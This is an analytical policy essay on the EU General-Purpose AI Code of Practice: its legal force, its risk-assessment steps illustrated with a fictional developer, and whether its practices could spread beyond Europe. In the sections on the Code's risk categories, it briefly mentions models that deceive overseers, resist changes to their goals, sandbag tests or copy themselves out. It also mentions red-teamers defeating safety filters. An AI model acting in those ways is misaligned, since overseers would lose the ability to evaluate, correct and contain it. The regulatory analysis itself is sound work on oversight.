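# Exporting the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: how European rules on frontier AI risk could spread to other jurisdictions

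## What the Code is and what exporting it would mean

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out how developers of AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the companies with the most capable models. It describes how they can look for and reduce severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

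Earlier efforts of this sort, including the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, were not backed by law. *From Code to Compliance* (2025), a policy brief that Prović co-wrote with Lisa Soder at the think tank Interface, presented the Code as the first such framework linked to binding legislation. Prović works at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. Whether the Code's practices can spread beyond Europe depends partly on the Code's legal status, which commentators often get wrong.

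### The duties behind the Code

Most of the AI Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products, and sorts them by use. Chapter V deals with the models underneath. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Under the European Commission's rougher everyday test, given in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, abbreviated FLOP) and it can generate language. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the regulatory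 concept of general-purpose AI to the Act.

A provider, in the Act's vocabulary, is the company or body that develops a model and places it on the market. Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended to July 2026:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request;
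- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

The first two duties do not apply to providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces). This exemption does not cover models that carry systemic risk.

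Systemic risk is the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Obligations on GPAI providers* that a provider may contest the presumption by arguing to the Commission that its model's particular characteristics make it safe enough to fall outside the category, and that the Commission keeps a public list of the models inside it.

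For these models, Article 55 adds further duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. It must notify the Commission that it has such a model, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. It must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The phrase "at Union level" ties this duty to risks in Europe, although tests of a model's capabilities produce much the same results wherever the provider sells the model.

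The compute threshold is the weakest part of the design. Prović reported in July 2025 that it would cover about 33 models, while the Code's drafters had meant their strictest rules for 5 to 15 providers. One provider can have several large models, so the mismatch is probably smaller than it looks. But training compute is a crude proxy for danger, and a threshold fixed in law covers more models every year as training runs grow. The Commission can change it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and in May 2026 said the threshold was under review.

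The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has had the power to investigate and enforce only since 2 August 2026. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, stressed that date to its members because a law passed that summer had postponed other parts of the Act.

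### Who wrote the Code

EU product law usually leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draft over several years. The rules in Chapter V needed that detail sooner, so Article 56 made codes of practice a stopgap until a standard exists. Codes entered the Act late, in the closed negotiations between Parliament and Council, apparently after the governments of France, Germany and Italy had argued in November 2023 for what they called mandatory self-regulation.

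The AI Office ran the process, but the text was drafted by thirteen independent experts, whom it appointed as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs. More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on successive drafts over eleven months. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Other participants resented this, but it has some basis in Article 56, which gives providers the leading role. Unlike a standards committee, the chairs did not need consensus, so they could keep a rule that most participants disliked. They finished more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May 2025.

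Most of the chairs worked at institutions outside the EU, in the United States, Britain and Canada. According to Prović, the drafters built on ideas already common to the Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima Process (principles for advanced AI that the group of rich democracies adopted in 2023) and American and British guidance. The copyright chapter instead follows existing EU law.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* links each chapter of the Code to particular duties. The Transparency chapter supplies a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter describes measures for a copyright policy; any provider can use them to meet Article 53. The template for the training summary is not part of the Code, and providers must use it whether or not they sign. The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments for meeting Article 55. A signatory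 writes a Framework for assessing, judging and reducing systemic risks across its models, then writes a Model Report for each model and sends it to the AI Office. Providers can sign one chapter alone, as xAI did with Safety and Security, but they must then prove compliance with the remaining duties some other way.

### What following the Code achieves in law

The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, keeps a widely used database of AI policies. Its entry, *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), makes the common mistake of saying that compliance with the Code "creates a presumption of conformity".

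A presumption of conformity is a specific legal benefit. A company that follows a harmonised standard counts as compliant on every point the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Article 55(2), which myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* reproduces, keeps that benefit for standards. It leaves providers of models with systemic risk three ways to show that they comply:

| What the provider does | What it gains |
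|---|---|
| Follows a European harmonised standard, once one exists | A presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duties |
| Follows an approved code of practice | A recognised means to "demonstrate compliance" until a standard appears |
| Neither | It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses |

Article 53(4) has the same structure for the duties that apply to all providers. Following the Code is therefore good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. The benefits of signing are mostly practical. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and says it will focus on whether they keep their commitments, while other providers can expect more requests for information. That may be reason enough for a large company to sign, though signing leaves it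 in a weaker position than the presumption would.

The original Article 56(6) of the Act allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity within the Union" by approving it through an implementing act, a binding decision taken with a committee of member states. Lawyers were unsure what general validity meant. On one reading, the code would have become the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it. For the 2025 Code, the Commission took the lighter step of publishing a finding, on 1 August 2025, that the Code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55. The Code remained non-binding, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

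The stronger power no longer exists. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which simplifies and delays parts of the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and replaced Article 56(6). The new article lets the Commission only assess a code, monitor it and publish a view on its adequacy. The legislators explained in recital 41 of the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, that formal approval was unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

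Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, and before that recital it was unclear whether a finding of adequacy amounted to approval. The legislators now state there that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (They cite Article 54(2), apparently a slip for 55(2).) The Commission may still write common rules itself under Article 56(9) if a code proves inadequate.

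The Code's force in Europe comes from Article 55 of the EU AI Act and from a regulator that can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A government outside the EU that copied the Code's text without a similar statute and regulator would be adding another set of voluntary commitments to the several that already exist.

### Reach and export

Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act covers providers that place models on the EU market, whether they are established inside or outside the Union (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A Californian company that offers a model with systemic risk in France must therefore comply with Article 55. So must a company that develops such a model but sells it there only as part of its own product.

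This is reach, which people often mistake for export. The company is obeying European law in the European market. It has no obligations under the Act for a model it never offers there, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP points out in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Its European filings also don't oblige it to give anything to a regulator in Brazil or Japan.

Export, as used here, starts where Article 55 has no force and the Code's practices take hold anyway. That can happen in four ways.

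Companies can apply the Code's practices outside the EU. A provider might write one Framework for its whole business, or delay a launch in every country because of a risk it found while preparing a Model Report for the EU. Scholars call this the de facto Brussels effect. No foreign law requires it, so the company can stop whenever it likes. Signing the Code does not guarantee it either, since a provider could in principle prepare full documentation for Europe and much less for everyone else.

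Legislatures outside the EU can write similar duties into law, which is the de jure Brussels effect. A parliament might require developers to publish a risk framework or report serious incidents, even if the law never mentions the EU. Such laws bind companies that never signed the Code and are harder to drop than voluntary commitments, but they need a majority to pass and an authority able to apply them.

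Standards bodies, international organisations and groups such as the G7 can write the Code's practices into their own texts. Governments can then adopt those practices without appearing to copy the EU. The practices are usually weakened along the way, because many parties have to agree on the text.

Regulators can also accept documents that a company prepared for the AI Office. For example, an authority with its own reporting rule might accept a Model Report instead of a separate filing. When two authorities do this for each other, the arrangement is called mutual recognition. The two laws can differ as long as they require overlapping information.

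In each case it is hard to tell export from coincidence. Prović describes the Code as designed less to export new European rules than to formalise international norms that were already emerging, and OpenAI and Anthropic had similar safety policies before it existed. A foreign law that requires a risk framework may therefore not derive from the Code. Better evidence would be an explicit reference to the Code, or foreign rules that include features the earlier commitments lacked, such as its reporting templates and its fixed points for assessment during a model's life.

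### Why some want it exported and others do not

The argument for exporting the Code is that other governments would benefit from safety work they cannot compel. Schwab and colleagues note that companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, while the risks affect every country. A model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. A government elsewhere can regulate how hospitals or banks use the product, but it cannot license or tax the developer. It still benefits if the developer already assesses its models to a European standard of care. Regulators might also learn how risk management works inside these companies. Prović expects Model Reports and incident logs to give the first empirical record of this, provided that authorities share what they find.

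Sceptics doubt both the template and the strategy. Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues summarise, argues that repeated delays have set back the AI Act, that enforcement against frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) is politically fragile, and that technology rules no longer spread abroad as quietly as they once did. He thinks countries without such developers should concentrate on how people use AI. Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, whom Schwab and colleagues also cite, object that international AI governance already neglects the priorities of the Global Majority, the countries outside the rich West where most people live. Many of these countries' governments care more about access to computing power, skills and models in their own languages than about rules for distant developers.

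The Code is also new. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and nobody can yet show that a Framework written under the Code has prevented harm. The approach also requires a regulator whose staff can read a Model Report critically. Prović listed the AI Office's expertise among the open problems in 2025, and a smaller country would find such people harder to hire. These are good reasons not to copy the whole Code into a statute, but much weaker reasons not to ask a company for a report it has already written for the AI Office.

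## How the Code's risk assessment works, step by step

The Safety and Security chapter divides its ten commitments into numbered measures and puts much of the technical detail in four appendices. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the full text online, along with a statement by the chairs who drafted the chapter. They call it "the best framework of its kind in the world" and a possible starting point for global standards.

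Most of the text describes a loop in which the provider identifies a model's risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the provider adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete the loop before putting the model on the market, and repeat it when something undermines the result.

This section illustrates the risk assessment with a fictional company, Halden, which has trained a model, H2, and wants to sell it in Europe. H2 is unusually good at programming. Halden's figures are all invented, and the Code sets no such figures.

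### Writing the Framework and listing the risks

The Framework that a signatory writes under Commitment 1 defines the company's levels of danger, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers, and outlines the safeguards each tier requires. It also specifies trigger points, such as an amount of training compute, at which staff will run quick tests on a model still in development. For each risk with tiers, the Framework includes the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

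The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. At least every twelve months after release, it must check whether the Framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it.

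Halden's Framework has three tiers for cyberattacks. A tier 1 model can explain known attacks to a beginner. A model reaches tier 2 if it completes at least half of 40 simulated intrusions into company networks without human help. Tier 3 has the same pass mark, but the networks belong to power stations and have much better defences. For tier 2, Halden promises filters for ordinary users and stronger protection against theft of the model.

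Commitment 2 is about finding the risks. Appendix 1.4 lists four that every signatory must examine:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to develop or obtain, or much more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, perhaps because it deceives them, resists changes to its goals or copies itself.
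- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The signatory must also look for risks beyond the four the Code specifies. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives examples ranging from major accidents to concentration of power and animal welfare. The signatory then narrows the list to risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A company that applies this filter strictly could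 plausibly end up with only the four specified risks.

For each remaining risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. In one of Halden's, a criminal gang uses H2 to break into dozens of hospitals and demand ransoms.

### Testing the model

Commitment 3 covers the analysis. The signatory gathers background information from research papers, incident databases and expert interviews. It tests the model, traces the steps by which a capability could lead to harm (risk modelling), and estimates how probable and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a range of figures or a word such as "moderate".

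Appendix 3 sets much stricter requirements for the tests themselves. Their results must be accurate, reproducible and a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the laboratory. Testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, using at least as much skill as the attackers in the scenario and tools like those customers will have. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. The appendix suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The European Commission's answers on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cite these testing rules as one of the places where the Code deals with autonomous use.

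The signatory must then bring in outside evaluators, one of the Code's more controversial requirements. The evaluators need relevant expertise and secure systems, and they may not depend on the company for money, operations or management. Appendix 3.5 allows two exceptions. A company that searches early and still finds nobody qualified can go ahead without outside evaluators, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty. A company can also skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which roughly means that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and creates no new way to cause harm.

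The second exception has a weakness, because the reference model need not have gone through the full assessment itself. Any model on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

Outside scrutiny continues after release under Measure 3.5, which requires the signatory to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its ground rules, and normally may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days. It must also monitor how the model behaves in use. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade-press article, reported that the AI Office told signatories in July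 2026 that they could analyse how customers use the model as part of this monitoring.

H2 completes 16 of the 40 simulated intrusions in Halden's own tests, or 40%. An outside firm with better tools gets it to complete 17.

### Deciding whether to release it

Both results are below Halden's pass mark of 50% for tier 2, but under Commitment 4 that isn't enough. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin, because testers may have missed something, the model may improve after the test, and safeguards may fail. Small samples also make the results uncertain. Sixteen successes in 40 attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 25% to 57%.

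Halden's Framework sets the margin at 15 percentage points, so the company treats any model that scores 35% or more as tier 2. H2 therefore counts as tier 2, and Halden may not release it without the safeguards it promised. Measure 4.2 applies the same rule to developing a model and to using it internally. A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable may have to restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market while it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

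Commitment 5 requires safeguards that hold up when people try to defeat them. The chapter's examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. Halden installs filters and hires specialists to get round them. They succeed in 36 of 200 attempts, or 18%, which is above the 10% maximum in Halden's Framework. Halden adds identity checks, suspends accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and reserves the unfiltered version for vetted security firms. In the second round the specialists succeed in 8 of 200 attempts, or 4%. The upper end of the 95% confidence range is below 8%, and Halden decides to release H2.

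Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners to reduce misuse and give defenders time to prepare. The article links this to the staged access that the Code recommends.

Halden's filters wouldn't help if someone stole the model's weights and ran a copy without them. Commitment 6 therefore requires a Security Goal, a statement of which attackers the company's defences must withstand. It must cover at least insiders, including AI models that might try to copy themselves out, and outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months on a budget of up to €1 million. It must also cover any other attackers the company expects, but the chapter doesn't say when that includes a foreign intelligence service. A model is exempt if anyone can already download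 a more capable one.

### Reports, responsibilities and incidents

Halden must now present its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report, as Commitment 7 requires. In it, Halden explains why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are and under what conditions the argument would no longer hold. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test so that officials can judge the evidence themselves. It also outlines how Halden plans to develop the model over the next six months.

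A signatory must give the AI Office the report by the day the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A signatory acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim version with the core argument. For its most capable models, a signatory updates the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a stronger model is less than a month from release, or the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

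Commitment 8 requires a signatory to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk management, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. One way to comply is to have a board committee oversee risk management and to name a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products. The company must fund these people properly and encourage a culture in which staff can challenge decisions.

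Commitment 9 sets deadlines for the company's first report after something goes wrong. The countdown starts when the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
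| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

If criminals used H2 to wreck a city's water supply, Halden would have two days to send a first report. It would then send an update at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code sets no separate deadline for near misses, although they can oblige a company to update its Model Report.

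Commitment 10 requires the signatory to keep detailed documentation for at least ten years after release and show it to the AI Office on request. The signatory must also publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Most of what the AI Office learns could therefore remain unpublished.

### Where these practices came from

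Much of this was familiar to the companies that signed the Code. At a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as Samsung, the Emirati firm G42 and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how it would keep risks below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't. They also promised to assign responsibility internally and to publish their frameworks. Commitments 1, 4 and 8 of the Code follow this outline closely. Even the Code's requirement to describe governments' influence on release decisions has a counterpart in the Seoul text.

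The Seoul commitments in turn drew on policies that developers had already written. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, which is the basic idea behind the Code's tiers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published three months later, tracked four categories of risk that are nearly the same as the Code's: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, treats the Code's Frameworks as another name for these company policies. It describes Model Reports as "basically system cards", the documents that developers already publish about new models.

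The drafters also went beyond companies' existing commitments and practices. The Code requires every signatory to examine manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. It makes outside evaluation the default, whereas the Seoul companies had only agreed to consider it as appropriate. The explicit safety margin and the unredacted report to a regulator also go beyond the Seoul commitments. Three of the four incident deadlines match those in Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, and the drafters added the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

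These mixed origins should make the Code easier to export, since a government in Seoul or Abu Dhabi would be adopting ideas that local companies have already endorsed. They also make it harder to tell whether a practice spread from the Code or arose independently. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its safety work fits the Code, but some of that work was older than the Code.

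### What another country could copy

Half of the ten commitments would work in another country's rulebook almost as they stand.

| Commitments | What another government would have to change |
|---|---|
| 3 (analysis), 4 (acceptance), 5 (safety mitigations), 6 (security), 8 (responsibility) | Almost nothing apart from a few references to EU law and the AI Office |
| 1 (Framework), 2 (identifying risks) | The authority that receives the Framework, deadlines that run from a notification under the AI Act, and the test of impact on the EU market |
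| 7 (Model Report), 9 (incidents), 10 (records) | The receiving authority, its confidentiality rules and the legal definition of a serious incident |

The easiest commitments to copy are mostly those the large developers had already accepted in some form, so copying them might not change much. Commitments 7 and 9 would add more in most countries, because they give a public authority evidence it could not otherwise demand. They also depend most on expert staff and secure systems.

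Even the part of the Code that other countries could copy needs someone to interpret it. The glossary reproduced by the Future of Life Institute defines "appropriate" in terms of best practices and the state of the art, and it defines best practice as what providers of these models accept among themselves. A country that adopted this wording would largely be asking companies to do what other companies do, unless it had a regulator willing to disagree with them.

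### Thresholds that providers choose themselves

Critics say the Code lets companies assess themselves, and on thresholds they are largely right. Measure 4.1 requires tiers for the four specified risks, but it does not say what level of capability belongs in each tier or how much risk is acceptable. If Halden had chosen a safety margin of 5 points instead of 15, H2 would have stayed in tier 1 and gone on sale without the extra safeguards. Halden could also have got this result by choosing harder intrusions for the test.

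*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found a similar problem with biological risks. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their results hard to compare. They also pay less consistent attention to special arrangements, such as trusted-access programmes, than to ordinary releases. Halden's unfiltered version for security firms is one such arrangement, and H2's public safeguards don't show how safe that version is.

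The complaint that the Code gives too little guidance is only partly fair. *EU AI Act*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, noted that the Code leaves open questions such as the criteria for reporting serious incidents. But the security appendix covers matters such as encryption and building access in detail, and the rules on testing and internal roles are fairly specific. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a favourable commentary, said the drafters had turned the Act's high-level requirements into "concrete standards". That description is reasonable for the procedures but not for the thresholds.

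There is a good case for leaving the thresholds open. Nobody has an agreed measure of how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous, and models quickly outgrow the tests people design for them. A pass mark fixed in 2025 could have become useless within a year, and the Act's compute threshold shows signs of becoming useless too. The recitals also encourage companies to find cheaper methods that give equal or better safety, which a rigid test could prevent. Companies' choice of tiers is still constrained, because the tiers must be measurable, at least one must lie above what the model has reached, and the company has to justify them in writing to a regulator.

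The strength of that defence depends on how the regulator interprets it, and in 2026 the AI Office began to say more about its interpretation. The Office meets signatories in a taskforce, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises the July meeting. According to Digital Magazin, the Office said there that companies could use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict evidence and procedures. Such clauses let a company accept a risk because its model adds little to the danger other models already pose. The restriction closes one of the easier ways to loosen a threshold, since a company could otherwise justify a higher risk by citing its least careful competitor.

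The European Commission has also published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a full-length report on how providers should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of each measure, compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist for assigning the four responsibilities. A regulator in another country could use most of that checklist without any connection to EU law.

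However, Commitment 8 was probably among the easier ones to interpret. Other industries have long experience with risk committees and internal audit, but none has an established limit for simulated intrusions. Common tests and reporting formats look more achievable in the near term than common thresholds, and some of GovAI's nine recommendations aim at this kind of comparability. Until regulators have common thresholds, a government that adopts the chapter will have to accept each company's own tiers or write its own. If several governments write their own, a model like H2 could be in tier 1 in one country and tier 2 in another.

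## Companies that follow the Code worldwide

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to explain why companies often follow EU rules in countries where no law makes them do so. In her account, a company that sells in Europe has to comply there, and may then find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than two. The best-known example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which changed how companies outside Europe handle personal data.

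Bradford thinks companies apply EU rules worldwide only when five conditions all hold. The EU must be a market that companies won't give up, with regulators able to write and enforce detailed rules. Those rules must be stricter than the rules elsewhere. Companies must be unable to escape them by moving, and must find it hard to treat Europe separately from their other markets. Most of these conditions hold at least partly for frontier AI models. The disagreement is mainly about the last, indivisibility, which probably determines how much of the Code can spread this way.

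### Size, capacity, strictness and escape

The EU has 450 million consumers (Christoph, 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*), which gives the companies that train frontier models a reason to stay in its market. These companies also sell in most other countries, where customers might receive the European version. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adapted Bradford's theory to the AI Act when it was still a proposal. Siegmann and Anderljung expected both the size of the EU market and the companies' sales elsewhere to help European rules spread worldwide. The largest American developers have since stayed in the European market, and most of them have signed the Code.

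The EU's regulatory capacity is harder to judge. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU's skill at drafting rules would make them easier to enforce and less cumbersome to follow, and that customers abroad might treat European compliance as a mark of quality. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the AI Office's new powers let it commission independent evaluations with access to source code. The Office has had little time to show how well it uses these powers.

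European rules can change conduct abroad only where they require more than companies would do anyway. The Code requires more in only a few areas, such as outside evaluation. It therefore has much less scope for a Brussels effect than the GDPR did, since many companies had to rebuild their systems to comply with the GDPR.

AI companies can't easily avoid the EU's rules by relocating. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes Bradford's condition of inelasticity as the limited ability of producers to divert their business from the regulated market. A bank can move a trading desk from Paris to New York, but a company that wants French customers has to serve the French market. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, even if they were trained in Texas.

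Siegmann and Anderljung also considered demand. If compliance makes a product worse or more expensive, some customers will leave, and offering a non-compliant version in other countries becomes more attractive. This matters little inside Europe, where the main competitors face the same rules, but elsewhere a developer that keeps its European safeguards could lose business to one that doesn't.

Early forecasts differed on how much the Act would influence AI governance abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected parts of it to spread, both through companies and through foreign legislation. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, from the same period, predicted a limited Brussels effect through either route, although EU lawmakers had cited the prospect of a Brussels effect as a reason to pass the Act quickly. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, a later essay in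 the Network Law Review, also predicted limited influence.

It is too early to say who was right. Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about high-risk products, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, but the Act's duties for those products do not apply yet. They were more cautious about general-purpose models, then called foundation models, which the proposal did not regulate separately. They suggested that developers might build such models to EU requirements so that their customers' products would comply by default. They also foresaw that legislators might add rules for these models, which the EU did in Chapter V.

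### One standard or two

Once a company has decided to sell in Europe, it pays for European compliance whatever it does elsewhere. That cost drops out of the decision about other markets. The company applies one standard everywhere when

A < S

where A is the added cost of applying a measure outside Europe, and S is the cost of keeping the two markets separate. A includes extra work, delays and lost sales, minus any gain from customers who trust the product more. S includes building, testing and running a second version. Siegmann and Anderljung call S the cost of differentiation. It is highest when developers have to practise "early forking", which means changing something fundamental early in development and then maintaining two sets of technology in parallel.

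Halden, the fictional developer of the model H2, can illustrate the choice. All the figures below are invented.

| Measure | Added cost outside Europe (A) | Cost of separating (S) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | €1 million in lost sales while launches elsewhere wait two weeks for the results | €3 million to run two launches and keep Europeans out of the first | One standard |
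| Refusals trained into the model | €6 million in lost sales to customers who dislike them | €20 million to train, test and run a second version | One standard |
| Report to a regulator | €1.5 million to adapt the report for other authorities and answer their questions | €0.1 million to send it only to the AI Office | Europe only |

Each result depends on details that could easily be different. If a competitor were about to launch, the two-week wait might cost Halden €5 million, so Halden would launch outside Europe first. If five other governments required their own reports, writing each from scratch might cost €4 million, so adapting the European report would be cheaper.

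Suppose Halden blocked dangerous requests with a filter in front of H2 instead of training H2 to refuse them. Switching the filter off outside Europe might cost €0.5 million, far less than the €6 million in lost sales. The Code lets Halden choose either safeguard as long as it works. A company that wants to treat Europe differently can therefore choose safeguards that it can switch off by country, such as the filters and identity checks that Halden added to H2.

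Separation has legal costs as well as engineering ones. If criminals used an unfiltered H2 against a Canadian hospital, Halden would have to explain why it had protected French hospitals but not Canadian ones, and its Model Report would be evidence that it had thought the safeguard necessary. A cautious legal department might add a good deal to S for that reason alone.

Bruegel's *European Union still caught AI copyright bind* (2025) calls compliance with the Code's transparency and safety parts easy. If so, A should be low for many measures, which favours a single worldwide standard. But when a measure is easy because developers already took it, its spread adds nothing new. Other measures are easy because they consist of paperwork, which companies can also easily confine to Europe.

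### The dispute over divisibility

In April 2026, Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, published an essay called *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*. As Schwab and colleagues summarise it, the GDPR spread because it led companies to rebuild the systems that collect, store and process personal data, after which they had no economic reason to maintain weaker systems for other countries.

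AI compliance is different in his account because the trained model can be identical in every market while the documents that accompany it vary. A provider can give European customers full risk assessments and disclosures, and give everyone else the minimum that local law requires. Running two tiers costs little because the company has already paid to build the model, which is the expensive part.

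Christoph makes an exception for frontier general-purpose models. Europe's rules on reducing risk might eventually require changes to the model itself, which would be expensive to confine to one market. He thinks the rules could shape practice only if the EU specified them early enough. Siegmann and Anderljung make much the same point about early forking: companies are more likely to meet a requirement that arrives after training by adding a filter or writing a document.

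Iradukunda reached a more optimistic conclusion in October 2025, in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety*, written for the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety. Schwab and colleagues briefly summarise the argument that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, not the products built on it. Making a different model for each market would be so expensive that the Code would become the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it. People in countries with no AI law of their own would then benefit from the European rules.

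Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm briefing written after August 2026, gives this view some practical support. It says that running separate versions of a model for different regions often takes too much computing power, so the firm expects some providers to make changes worldwide where they can tolerate the effect on their products.

Still, Iradukunda's "throughout" goes too far, because some measures concern a model without being part of it. A company can vary filters and staged access by country while every customer uses the same weights. It can also send its Model Reports and incident reports only to Brussels. Christoph's argument fits these measures well.

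Other parts of the chapter are hard to apply only in Europe. Security is probably the hardest. Protecting only the European copies of a model would be pointless, because a thief who copies the weights from a server in Virginia has the same model that Europeans use. A company also has only one board, so a risk committee created under Commitment 8 will oversee the whole business unless the company limits its remit. And once testers have found that a model can help design a weapon, the company knows that the model has this ability wherever it is used.

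The company does not have to act on that knowledge everywhere. It could finish its European evaluation, find a serious risk, and release the model elsewhere with weaker safeguards, though it might not dare to. So Iradukunda is mostly right about what companies will know and how they will protect their models, and Christoph is mostly right about what they will disclose. On safeguards, the answer lies between their positions and depends on which ones the company picks.

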